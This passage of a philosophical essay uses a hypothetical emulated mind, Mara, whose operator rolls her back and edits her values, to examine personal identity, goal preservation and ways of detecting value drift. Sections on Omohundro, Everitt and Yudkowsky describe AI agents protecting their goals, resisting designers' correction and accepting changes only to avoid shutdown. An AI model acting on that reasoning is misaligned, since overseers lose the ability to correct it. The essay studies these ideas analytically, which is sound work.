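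Treating a rollback as the end of a branch still seems more helpful than calling every rollback a death, because it accounts for the branch's length. When the operator rolls Mara back by an hour, the Mara who continues has almost everything that the lost one had. After ten years, the lost Mara might have had new friends, a different view of teaching and little interest in what she had wanted a decade earlier. For her, the rollback would be close to an ordinary death. Repetition also matters, because a thousand one-hour rollbacks would erase a thousand hours of experience, although no single Mara would have lost more than one. If she was miserable during those hours, that misery still happened, even though she no longer remembers it.

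### People who cannot remember their own lives

Nobody has returned a human brain to a saved state, but some people with severe amnesia keep almost nothing of what happens to them. In one of the best-documented cases, a motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of K.C.'s hippocampus, a brain structure essential for remembering personal experiences. He could no longer recall anything that had happened to him, before or after the accident, but he still knew facts about his earlier life, such as that he had finished high school and that his brother had died. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. said he didn't know and described his state of mind as blank.

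*Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of whether K.C. still cared about the future. In one, he chose between a smaller amount of money soon and a larger amount after a delay of up to ten years. He was willing to wait if the later reward was large enough, which someone who lived only in the present would not have done. His choices were statistically indistinguishable from those of healthy people his age. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the first percentile for living for present pleasure and much higher for concern about the future.

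After a cardiac arrest deprived his brain of oxygen, a man known as D.B. could not recall a single thing he had done. According to *Sameness and the self*, researchers twice asked him which personality traits described him. His answers were consistent and agreed with how other people saw him, including his daughter, who lived with him.

These cases suggest that people can keep stable preferences and a stable character without recalling the experiences that formed them. That gives some support to Shulman's assumption that a copy with no memory of earlier runs could keep working towards the same aims. The cases are weaker evidence about whether anyone survives a rollback. K.C.'s brain continued from one day to the next, so his habits and moods could still change even if he couldn't remember why, whereas a rollback would undo those changes along with the memories.

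K.C.'s personality did change after the accident that caused his amnesia. He had been a daredevil who drank and worked as a roadie for rock bands, and he became calm and content. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that he and others described his earlier self as extroverted, but that afterwards he rarely started a conversation. Amnesia alone probably doesn't explain the change, because the accident damaged several other parts of his brain, and Craver and colleagues note that no study has found a temperament typical of amnesic people.

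When researchers asked K.C. to describe himself, he described the calm man he had become, though he couldn't remember any occasion on which he had behaved that way. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes what he had learned about himself to his memory for facts, which it describes as essentially intact, although Craver and colleagues say he had some difficulty learning new facts. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, had lost much more of her ability to learn new facts, and her picture of herself did not reflect how dementia had changed her.

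K.C. changed from a daredevil into a quieter man in 1981, but he survived, and few people would say that one man died and another took his place. A rollback may do the reverse to Mara, preserving her love of teaching exactly as it was on Sunday but ending the life of the woman who taught on Friday.

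## Would a mind accept the next change to its own values?

So far the operator has changed Mara without asking her. Suppose it now explains each change on Sunday afternoon and goes ahead only if she agrees. This week it offers the value edit that would make her care about sales figures instead of teaching, and it truthfully promises that she will be happy afterwards.

### Judging the future by present values

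Mara has reason to refuse because she wants children to understand fractions. The woman who woke on Monday would not care whether they did, so fewer of them probably would. The promise of happiness gives Mara little reason to accept, because her own happiness isn't her goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its goals. He represents goals by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent would protect its current function because acting on a different one in the future will usually produce outcomes that the current one rates lower. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them, after which it would work against everything it had wanted.

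In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, from Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, Gandhi does not want anyone to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would kill people if he took it, and he thinks that would be terrible. Yudkowsky adds that an agent may want to keep its values but be unable to, because it may not understand itself well enough to know which changes would affect them. Mara would refuse an edit labelled "stop caring about teaching", but she might agree to one that helped her sleep and, without her knowing, also made her less patient with children.

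An agent's present goals sometimes give it a reason to accept new ones. Omohundro mentions an agent that acquires a taste for costly revenge and lets its opponents know, to deter attacks. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he observes that an agent may also accept changed goals if it would otherwise be shut down. If Mara had to choose between deletion and an edit that left her teaching one day a week, her love of teaching would give her a reason to choose the edit. Her agreement would show only that she thought deletion was worse.

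The argument also assumes that Mara's getting what she wants depends on her. If she cares only that the children learn, and an equally good teacher is ready to take her class, they will learn just as much if she accepts the edit. She would refuse only if she also cared about something else, such as being the one who teaches them.

### Three ways of looking ahead

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically which agents would change their own goals. They define three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future:

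- A *hedonistic* agent rates each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent rates the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it would now, even after a change to its goals.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what it would actually do after the change.

Suppose that by Mara's present values a term of teaching is worth 0.8 and a term without teaching is worth 0. Each term counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, so a value of 1 in every term adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The operator offers an edit that would make every term seem perfect to her, worth 1 whatever happened. If she accepted, she would finish this term's teaching and never teach again, because anything would please her equally.

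| How Mara looks ahead | Total if she refuses | Total if she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic Mara accepts. The ignorant Mara expects to go on teaching either way, so she is indifferent and might accept by accident. The realistic Mara refuses.

Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it reset its utility function to the maximum for every situation. A hedonistic program would use the bug and stop trying to win at chess, whereas a realistic one would leave the bug alone because using it would mean winning fewer games. The realistic program might still alter itself in harmless ways, such as calculating faster.

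The proof covers only changes that an agent makes to itself. It nearly fits an offer that Mara is free to refuse, but not an edit the operator makes without asking. The model also assumes that the agent knows what each change would do, and Yudkowsky's point about skill is a reason to doubt that.

Mara would probably reason in more than one of these ways. She is a realistic agent when she thinks about her pupils. A friend who tells her she'll be happy in sales and won't miss the classroom is inviting her to think like a hedonistic agent.

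If Mara did accept the sales edit, then the next Sunday the operator would have to ask a woman who cared about sales figures whether she wanted her love of teaching back. She would have as good a reason to refuse as she had the week before, when she still loved teaching. Asking for consent therefore tends to preserve whichever values are in place, including any the operator installed before it began to ask.

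### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable means to one's ends, requires an agent to keep its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it never has the goal while failing to achieve it because it gave it up.

A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. On the second day she does nothing wrong by her own standards, since she no longer cares about the wall. But the critic thinks it was irrational of her not to press the button, because she still wanted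 the wall to be blue and had to keep the goal to finish painting it.

Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He denies only that abandoning the goal is a mistake in choosing means, because the agent no longer wants what it later fails to achieve.

Another participant suspects that the disagreement is about what a goal is. If having a goal means only aiming at something for the time being, perhaps Marian can drop it without error. But Mara's attachment to teaching is more than that. Frankfurt thinks that caring about something includes wanting to go on caring about it. If he is right, letting the attachment lapse would go against something Mara already wants. So even if Southan and his colleagues are right about goals in general, people still have reason to protect the things they care about.

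### A million dollars a pill

Gandhi would refuse a pill that would turn him into a murderer. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander (2012) imagines offering him $1 million to take a weaker pill that reduces his reluctance to kill by only 1 per cent. He would still be one of the most peaceful people alive, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he takes the pill. Someone then offers him another on the same terms.

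Suppose that after careful thought the original Gandhi decides to take five pills and stop at 95 per cent, the lowest level at which he can be sure of remaining a pacifist. But by the time he considers a sixth pill, he cares a little less about pacifism. If he is always comfortable with becoming 5 points more murderous than he already is, he will take five more.

| Gandhi's reluctance when he decides | Where he means to stop | Total received by then |
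|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | $5 million |
| 95% | 90% | $10 million |
| 90% | 85% | $15 million |
| 50% | 45% | $55 million |
| 5% | 0% | $100 million |

He ends up as the murderer he had refused to become, even though each of the hundred pills seemed worth taking to him at the time.

Alexander thinks it would be odd for Gandhi to refuse even the first pill, since he would be turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that might never show in his behaviour. He suggests that Gandhi set a limit beforehand, which he calls a Schelling fence, and attach a penalty to breaking it. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The choice of 95 per cent may be arbitrary, but once Gandhi has committed to it, crossing it means giving up the only limit he had reason to trust.

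Gandhi could in principle stop without an oath if every later Gandhi looked far enough ahead. A Gandhi at 5 per cent will slide to 0, because he can tolerate a loss of 5 points. A Gandhi at 6 per cent can foresee that taking one pill would lead him to 0, and he stops because he can't accept a loss of 6 points. By the same reasoning, a Gandhi at 12 per cent stops rather than slide to 6, and so on up to 96. The original Gandhi would therefore take four pills and keep $4 million. But this depends on nobody making a mistake, and it requires more exact self-knowledge than an oath does. If the Gandhi at 96 per cent thinks he is at 97, he takes another pill, and the next stopping point is 90.

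If the operator asks Mara every Sunday to consent to a small edit, she is in Gandhi's position. The operator might offer to run her pupils' lessons free for a month in return for a slight reduction in her love of teaching. She could agree to fifty such edits and end up with values she would have rejected if the operator had proposed all the edits on the first Sunday. Because the earlier edits had already changed her each time she agreed, her weekly consent doesn't show that the original Mara would have accepted the result.

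Mara could set a limit, as Gandhi does, though whether anyone should hold a later Mara to it is a separate question. The limit works only if the edits don't weaken her respect for it. Gandhi's pills affect only his reluctance to kill, so when that has fallen to 95 per cent he still values his oath and his possessions. If one of the operator's edits also made Mara care less about keeping promises, it would weaken the limit along with the value the limit was supposed to protect.

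### Never trying a cigarette

Some changes in desire happen only if a person has a certain experience. Byrnes writes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He worries that he might enjoy smoking, because the pleasure would make him want more.

He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying new actions to see what reward they bring. An agent that explores everything will find whatever its reward system responds to most strongly, and this will change its desires. An agent that understands this about itself can choose to leave some things untried.

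If the operator offered Mara a free afternoon in the sales office, with the reward for selling turned up very high, she could decline even if she expected to enjoy it. Her reason would be the same as Byrnes's for declining a cigarette. This reasoning would not protect her from a value edit, or from an instant change like the one in the salt-deprived rats.

Whether it is wise to leave something untried depends on whether the desires this protects are good. Byrnes makes this point about AI systems, where the same caution could preserve either a motive the programmers wanted or one they were trying to correct. It also applies to people. A man who has never eaten foreign food because he is afraid he might like it has kept his tastes unchanged, but he has also missed food he might have enjoyed.

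### Changes people welcome

Byrnes thinks the argument for keeping one's values usually holds, but not always. It is strongest for someone with a long project. He imagines a man who has spent years campaigning for nuclear disarmament and is making steady progress. Someone offers the man a drug or a meditation course that will leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. The man refuses because he would stop working on disarmament.

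People are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades, and say that they are older and wiser. There is reason to discount this approval, because they are judging the change by the values it gave them. But some people look forward to changing while they still have their old values. A teenager may hope to become less anxious about what others think, and a new parent may hope to become more patient.

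Such hopes are possible because people have values about their own desires. Parfit would have been glad if hypnosis had removed his laziness, and Korsgaard's coward wants surgery to make him brave. If Mara wished she were less irritable with slow pupils, she could accept an edit to her temper because she loves teaching. A realistic agent would make the same choice, since the change would help it achieve what it already wants.

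She might also accept a change that served no purpose. If the operator offered to make her prefer jazz to folk music, she might agree, because nothing she cares about depends on which she likes. Mr B. switched between preferring Johnny Cash and preferring the Rolling Stones, and apparently didn't mind in either state. The argument gives a person a reason to protect a taste only if something else she cares about depends on it, or if she cares about having that taste.

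The argument is harder to reconcile with being open to learning. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It will also resist its designers if they try to correct a wrong goal they gave it. If Mara reasoned this way about everything, she would have to avoid any book or conversation that might persuade her that something mattered more than teaching. Most people would call that closed-minded. They want to keep their present values unless they find a good reason to change them, so they also value being able to change them for good reasons. Someone who wants this can consistently refuse the operator's edit and still read a book that might change their values.

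### Choosing to become a vampire

Sometimes a person can't judge a change in advance because she doesn't know what it would be like. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Friends who have already accepted are delighted and say that only a vampire can understand how good it is. But they may be lying, or the bite may have distorted what they want.

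Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also changes what she most cares about. Having a first child can do both. A couple can read about parenthood and ask their friends, but Paul thinks they can't learn from this what their own life as parents would be like. Some parents get roughly what they expected, and some find that parenthood doesn't suit them. Others are surprised, but becoming a parent changes them so much that they welcome the surprise.

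Mara knows what selling is like, but she has never loved it. The operator could copy her, edit the copy and let the two of them talk, which would help her more than Dracula's friends could. The copy would know her better than any friend does, but its enthusiasm would prove very little, because the edit would have made it enthusiastic whatever its new life was like. Mara would do better to ask it for facts, such as how it spends its days and whether it still rings her sister, and judge them by her own values.

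The operator could also let her try the new life and come back, which would remove much of what makes Paul's examples momentous. A full rollback would erase her memory of the trial, but if the operator reversed only the edit, she would know what loving sales had been like the next time she received the offer. She would have to arrange the return beforehand, because once she loved sales, she might not agree to it.

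According to Bykvist's (2015) review of *Transformative Experience*, Paul thinks a person can rationally choose such a life if she values discovering what it is like, whether or not it turns out well. Valuing discovery could justify trying something new, but it doesn't help much in choosing between new things, because curiosity gives Mara as much reason to try a passion for gambling as a passion for sales.

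Chang argues in *Transformative Choices* that choices like Paul's pose no special difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. That seems right for Mara if she is deciding on the children's behalf, because she doesn't need to know how it feels to love sales to predict that they will lose a teacher. Paul's difficulty arises when a person's decision depends on what her own life will be like, as it does for many people deciding whether to have a child.

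A transformation can happen without a single momentous decision. Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many build up gradually, as Mara's would under weekly edits.

### Learning to care about something new

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people can work towards a value they don't yet have. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she uses two changes in her own life to distinguish this from a more ordinary kind of self-improvement.

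Callard was a vegetarian when she visited relatives in Hungary, who put meat in nearly every dish. She decided that refusing the food made her a bad guest, so she started eating meat and even tried to enjoy it, as she thought a good guest should. She calls this self-cultivation. She already valued hospitality, so she could see beforehand exactly what she would gain.

In her early twenties she began a doctorate in Classics. She could not have explained clearly what she hoped to get from it, because she didn't yet understand what was valuable about a classicist's life, though she saw enough to want to see more. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome and speak Latin there. She was trying to learn to care about these texts for their own sake, which she calls aspiration.

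An aspirant can't justify the change entirely by the values she starts with, though the argument for keeping one's values seems to require this. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard proposes that aspirants act on a special kind of reason. Someone learning to appreciate classical music knows that she doesn't yet hear what there is to hear, and this gives her a reason to keep listening.

Callard's account explains how Mara could rationally leave teaching for something she doesn't yet love. It is less useful for telling a good change from a bad one in advance, because it covers only changes for the better. A person being drawn into a cult might also feel that she has glimpsed something she doesn't fully understand.

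For Callard, a change is a person's own work if she makes it because she sees a reason to be different. If Mara had spent a year learning to love Greek poetry and the operator offered to finish the job overnight, she could accept for such a reason, and the change would be her own work. But Callard thinks valuing something involves understanding why it is good, as well as having a strong feeling about it. A person who values a painting gets part of that understanding through the pleasure she takes in its details. The operator would have to give Mara the same kind of understanding of the poetry.

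Even if it could, Mara would lose the chance to change her mind along the way. Callard describes her own career in Classics as "brief and doomed". If someone had installed a complete love of the subject in her first week, she would probably have stayed.

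## How could anyone tell whether the values and the person have survived?

Suppose Mara turns down the sales edit and the operator promises to leave her values alone. The operator might be lying, or might damage her values by accident while repairing something else. Mara's sister wants to check every Monday that Mara still cares about teaching and is still Mara. The sister could ask people who know Mara, ask Mara herself, or watch what Mara chooses. With the operator's help, she could also find out whether Mara's earlier and later selves accept each other's values, or compare the stored files.

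### What other people go by

Families already make such judgements about relatives with brain injuries or dementia, and psychologists have tried to work out what those judgements are based on. Early experiments pointed to memory. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) describes a 2010 study by Nichols and Bruno in which participants considered an imaginary case where surgeons move the brain of a man called Jim into another body. Participants thought the patient was still Jim if he kept his memories, but not if he lost them.

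In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) compared memory with other parts of the mind. They asked 148 Americans to read about a man named Jim, whose surgeons replace damaged parts of his brain after a car accident. Each participant read one of five endings and rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

| What Jim lost | Average rating |
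|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| His memories of his life | 3.7 |
| His desires | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

In a second study, 209 people rated how much a pill that removed a single trait would change someone. Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, personality traits 52, desires 40 and memories 39. Losing all memory of commuting to work scored 22 per cent, less than being cured of short sight. Moral traits also ranked first in three more studies, about souls, reincarnation and old age. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records a successful repetition in 2025.

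Mara's love of teaching might matter little by this standard. Removing someone's wish to be a doctor scored only 36 per cent, barely more than the cure for short sight. People might take the loss more seriously if they saw her teaching as devotion to children, or as the purpose of her life. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose concluded from three studies that purpose directly affects judgements of identity, but moral character does not. On their view, the sales edit could make Mara seem like someone else even if she stayed just as kind.

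All these people were judging imaginary cases. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 people, mostly spouses, from online support groups for the families and friends of patients with three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease damages memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly damages movement. They rated, from 1 to 5, how far the patient was still the same person underneath. The average ratings were 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 4.2 for ALS.

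The researchers then estimated how much each symptom contributed. With the other symptoms held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. Memory loss had no measurable effect. This result may understate memory's importance, because among the 114 Alzheimer's cases alone the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, although a sample of that size could produce such a figure by chance. The same person supplied both sets of ratings, so a wife who felt she had lost her husband may have judged his character more harshly.

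Whether people think someone has survived a change depends on its direction as well as its size. In 2015 the philosopher Kevin Tobia adapted the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head. Some participants read that a kind man had become cruel, and others that a cruel man had become kind. In both versions, a character called Art thought that Phineas had changed but was still the same person, while another called Bart thought that Phineas no longer existed. Participants agreed more with Bart when Phineas had become cruel. In LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity*, Tobia suggests that the same effect may partly explain the appeal of Parfit's Russian nobleman example, because readers may see the loss of the nobleman's ideals as a change for the worse.

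This is awkward for Mara's sister, because people disagree about what counts as worse. A friend who always thought Mara was wasting her talents in a classroom might meet the sales-minded Mara and say she had finally found herself.

### Similar, or the same individual?

Starmans and Bloom objected in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that many of these experiments don't distinguish similarity from personal identity. Like Adrian's wife, people who say that a man isn't the same person usually mean that he has changed a lot. Urminsky and Bartels give the example of someone who says both "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today", and sees no inconsistency.

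Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two meanings of "the same". *Tas pats* means the same individual, and *toks pats* means the same in kind. According to Everett and colleagues, when researchers made this distinction explicit, Lithuanian participants became more willing to say that someone who had lost his memories was the same person.

Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, repeated Tobia's experiment and then used a simpler method, asking how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors. Of the 268 participants in the analysis, 93 per cent counted one person when Phineas had improved and 92 per cent when he had deteriorated. They still leaned further towards Bart when Phineas had become cruel than when he had improved, but even then their average was closer to Art's view, at 3.3 on a scale from 1 for full agreement with Art to 7 for full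 agreement with Bart. In a second experiment, 171 people read the story of Jim's surgery, and 93 per cent counted one person after he had lost his conscience and 91 per cent after he had lost his memories.

De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, reply that similarity can't explain why the direction of a moral change matters. A change from kind to cruel is as large as a change from cruel to kind, yet people say that the man who improves is still himself. The researchers think people believe that everyone has a morally good essence, which emerges when someone improves and is destroyed when they deteriorate.

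Starmans and Bloom accept that people may see kindness as the most important thing about a man called Bob, but deny that people therefore think he stops existing when he becomes cruel. If surgeons put another man's brain into Bob's body, we would give that person a new name and legal identity, but nobody does this for a man who has become immoral. Starmans and Bloom seem to be right, and the head counts support them. De Freitas and colleagues accept that the same body with the same birthdate is still there, so they could answer that people were counting bodies. The experiments don't rule this out, and people couldn't count Mara that way because Mara no longer has a body.

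Everett and colleagues tried to settle the question by asking about duties, because we owe some duties to particular people and not to others who resemble them. They asked 290 Americans to imagine that a mad scientist had put the brain of someone close to them into a stranger's body, and the stranger's brain into that person's body. Both patients were dying, and there was medicine for only one. When the patients had lost their memories, 5 per cent of participants chose to save neither, compared with 23 per cent when the patients had lost their consciences. A second study, in which 288 people decided whom to take home and nurse, did not reproduce this difference. The reasoning is also open to doubt, because a woman might think she owed less to a husband who no longer cared whether anyone suffered, yet be certain that he was her husband.

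People's judgements about debts are no clearer. *When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?* (Hamm, 2023) describes research by John Protzko and colleagues on who should honour a dead person's obligations after that person's brain is transplanted. About a third of people thought the obligations followed the body, about a third thought they followed the mind, and the rest divided them between the two. Accountants, lawyers and bankers favoured the body more than other people did. If they applied the same rule to Mara, they might say that her debts ended when her body died.

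Copies confuse people even more. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) discusses a study in which a machine copies a man called Derek to two planets. One copy hugs his wife and the other hugs his mother. Seventy per cent of participants said Derek had hugged both women, although the copies could go on to lead separate lives. In their own experiments, De Freitas and Rips found that fewer people identified both copies with the original once they understood the practical consequences, such as whether both could share a bedroom with his spouse.

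Other people's impressions are therefore useful for noticing that Mara's character has changed, but poor evidence of whether she is numerically the same person. The remaining tests don't help with that question either, because the two copies the operator made on Sunday night would pass them equally well. To find out whether Monday's Mara is the individual who taught on Friday, her sister would need a reliable log of what the operator did, including whether it let the program continue or restarted it from a save, and a theory of identity to interpret the log. Testing whether Mara's values have survived is easier.

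### Asking Mara

Mara's own answer is the easiest evidence to get, and sometimes it is good. The patient who felt as if someone else were having her desires noticed the change herself and told her therapist. But Mara can report a loss only if she has something to compare her present self with, and an operator who edited her values could also replace the memories that conflicted with the new ones.

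Strohminger and Nichols give similar reasons for questioning relatives instead of patients. People with dementia are often unaware of their illness, and as their memory worsens, they become less able to compare themselves with who they used to be.

An edit can also change what a person regards as a loss. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people with more psychopathic traits gave moral traits less extra weight, or none, when judging whether someone was still the same person. If an edit that made Mara callous had the same effect on her, she would care less about her pupils and see less reason to mention the change.

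Mara's sister can avoid some of these problems by not asking her to remember anything. Every Monday she could ask how much Mara would mind never teaching again, write down the answer and compare it with earlier answers. She has more reason to believe Mara if Mara says that something is wrong than if she says that nothing has changed, because many kinds of edit would leave Mara saying that nothing had changed, and a dishonest operator would want her to say it.

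### What she would give up for a lesson

When Mara says she cares about teaching a great deal, she decides for herself what counts as a great deal. A choice between two things she wants is more informative. Suppose the company gives her some free hours each week, and her sister offers extra lessons with a struggling pupil in exchange for some of them. If Mara is willing to give up three hours for a lesson in March but only one in May, lessons have lost value for her compared with free time. She may just be more tired, so her sister should also offer other exchanges, such as a lesson in place of a concert.

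Single choices vary too much to be reliable evidence of a change in values. Suppose Mara accepts 18 of 20 lessons before a night of maintenance and 15 of 20 afterwards. Her acceptance rate has fallen 15 points, from 90 to 75 per cent. But the standard error, which measures how much chance typically moves such a difference, is about 12 points, so she may not have changed. If she accepted 180 of 200 before and 150 of 200 afterwards, the standard error would be under 4 points, and chance would be a poor explanation for the same 15-point drop.

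The operator could roll her back after each trial, and so run hundreds without boring her or letting her guess their purpose. If rollback ends a branch of someone's life, though, it would be disturbing to use it just to check whether she still likes her job.

Choices also don't reveal the reasons behind them. On the Monday after the reward edit, Mara would still choose to give lessons because her learned estimate V would not yet have fallen. A few weeks later, she might avoid lessons she still thinks are worth giving. She might also choose to teach only because she fears the company will delete her otherwise.

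Her sister can separate some of these motives by changing the terms of the choice. She could get the company to guarantee that Mara will keep running whatever she decides, then see whether Mara still wants to give the lesson. She could also offer an equally good substitute teacher, to see whether Mara wants to teach the children herself or only wants them to learn.

### Whether each self would accept the other's values

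Mara's choices show what she prefers now, but a person can change her preferences and be right to do so. Few people would say that a teacher who learns patience has lost her values. One way to distinguish this kind of change from the sales edit is to ask the earlier and later Mara what each thinks of the other's values.

| | Monday's Mara accepts Sunday's values | Monday's Mara rejects Sunday's values |
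|---|---|---|
| **Sunday's Mara accepts Monday's values** | She has become more patient with slow pupils, as she had hoped | She no longer craves praise, as she had hoped, and thinks she was foolish to crave it |
| **Sunday's Mara rejects Monday's values** | She has acquired a craving for sales bonuses and wants to be rid of it | She cares about sales figures instead of teaching |

Ordinary people can take only half of this test. A woman of fifty can judge what she cared about at twenty, but at twenty she could only guess what she would care about at fifty. In Mara's case, the operator could run the saved file, describe Monday's values to the earlier Mara and ask her what she thinks of them.

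The earlier Mara's opinion is essential because the operator can produce the later Mara's approval. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”* mentions commentator Jennifer Rowe's suggestion that people might be readier to see the changed Gage as the same man if he consciously embraced his new character. If so, an operator could reassure Mara's friends by installing a love of sales and pride in having found it. The earlier Mara would not have that installed pride, so her objection would still count.

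An earlier self's objection doesn't prove that the change was bad. Huckleberry Finn's conscience would have condemned a later Huck who was openly against slavery. An earlier self can also accept too much, as Gandhi does in the thought experiment where he agrees to take the first of a hundred pills, each of which makes him slightly more willing to murder.

### Comparing the files

On the Monday after the reward edit, Mara would pass every test described so far. Her friends would see the same keen teacher, she would say she loved teaching, she would choose the lesson, and her earlier and later selves would agree about what matters. But comparing Sunday's file with Monday's would reveal the altered setting before she had taught a lesson.

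But Mara's file also changes whenever she learns a pupil's name, so a list of differences is not enough. An engineer would have to identify the parts that matter and measure what they do. The engineer could, for example, present the same thousand imagined events to both files, such as a child's first correct answer or a rise in sales, and record how strongly each file's reward system responds to each event. The correlation between the two sets of responses is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them.

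Correlation ignores the overall strength of responses, so if the operator halved every response, Mara would enjoy everything half as much and the correlation would still be 1. It also gives every event the same importance. Suppose her strongest response, three standard deviations above her average, is to a child understanding something. If the operator turns it into an equally strong aversion and leaves the other 999 responses the same, the correlation falls only to about 0.98. The engineer could give that event more weight, but she would first have to know that it mattered to Mara.

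She would also need a theory of what a value is. If Schroeder is right, she should measure the reward profile. If Pober is right, she should measure V, and if Bratman is right, she should look for standing policies, which may be much harder to find in a file. Two quite different sets of numbers might also produce the same commitment, as two programs can do the same calculation in different ways.

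The table compares what each test would reveal in three cases. In the second case, the operator replaces both Mara's love of teaching and the memories that conflict with her new ambition.

| Test | Reward edit, first morning | Value edit with replaced memories | Rollback by one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | Nothing | A change, if they knew her before | A lost week, but the same character |
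| Self-report | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone kept her earlier answers | Nothing, until she sees the date |
| Choices | Nothing | A change from her earlier choices | The choices she made a week ago |
| Acceptance in both directions | Both selves accept | The earlier Mara objects | Both selves accept |
| Stored files | An altered reward setting | Many alterations | An exact match with the save |

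### Steps too small to notice

Suppose the engineer decides that Mara's values have survived if the correlation with the previous week's profile is at least 0.95. Every Sunday the operator makes an edit that leaves it at 0.98, so Mara passes every week. If correlations multiply, her correlation with the original profile after n edits is

0.98^n

The score is 0.96 after two edits and 0.94 after three, which is below the threshold even though no single edit came close to failing. After a year of weekly edits, it is 0.35.

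Correlations multiply in this way when each edit changes the profile in a direction unrelated to the earlier edits. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two profiles after each profile's average is subtracted, so a correlation of 0.98 corresponds to about 11.5 degrees. An operator who always pushed in the same direction would add 11.5 degrees to that angle each week, while one who reversed each edit the following Sunday would keep returning Mara to her original profile.

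| Edits | Unrelated directions | Same direction every time | Each edit reversed by the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.85 | −0.03 | 1.00 |

If an operator pushed the mind steadily towards sales, it would fail the comparison with the original after the second edit, and after eight edits the two profiles would have almost nothing in common. The weekly check would give 0.98 in every cell of the table, so it can't distinguish this operator from one who undoes each change.

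The difficulty affects any rule that treats two minds as the same when they are similar enough. Numerical identity is transitive, as Reid's story of the general assumes, so if A is the same person as B and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Similarity above a threshold isn't transitive, and Nichols notes that Parfit's psychological connectedness isn't either. A similarity rule can measure how far Mara's values have moved, but it can't define what it is to be the same person.

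Public opinion would not provide a sensible threshold either. De Freitas and Rips report a study about a man who receives brain tissue from a dead donor to repair an injury. Most participants agreed that his identity had changed when all of his brain tissue came from the donor, but not when three-quarters of it did.

Mara's sister should therefore compare each new profile with the first one as well as with last week's. But if she always requires a close match with the first profile, Mara will eventually fail the comparison even if the operator never alters her, because Mara will have learned things and grown older.

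### How much do people change anyway?

To choose a fair threshold, the sister needs to know how much people's values change when nobody edits them. Psychologists study this by giving the same adults a questionnaire about their values several years apart. They generally find that people keep similar but not identical priorities, and that the answers differ more after longer intervals.

Some of that difference comes from the questionnaire, since people's answers vary even when they repeat it after a few weeks. Suppose two sets of answers from someone whose values have not changed correlate at 0.9. If her values then changed, with a true correlation of 0.98 between the old and new values, her answers would correlate at 0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 0.88. A threshold of 0.95 would fail almost everyone, including people nobody had edited. Comparing files would avoid this problem because the engineer can present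 the same events to each file under the same conditions.

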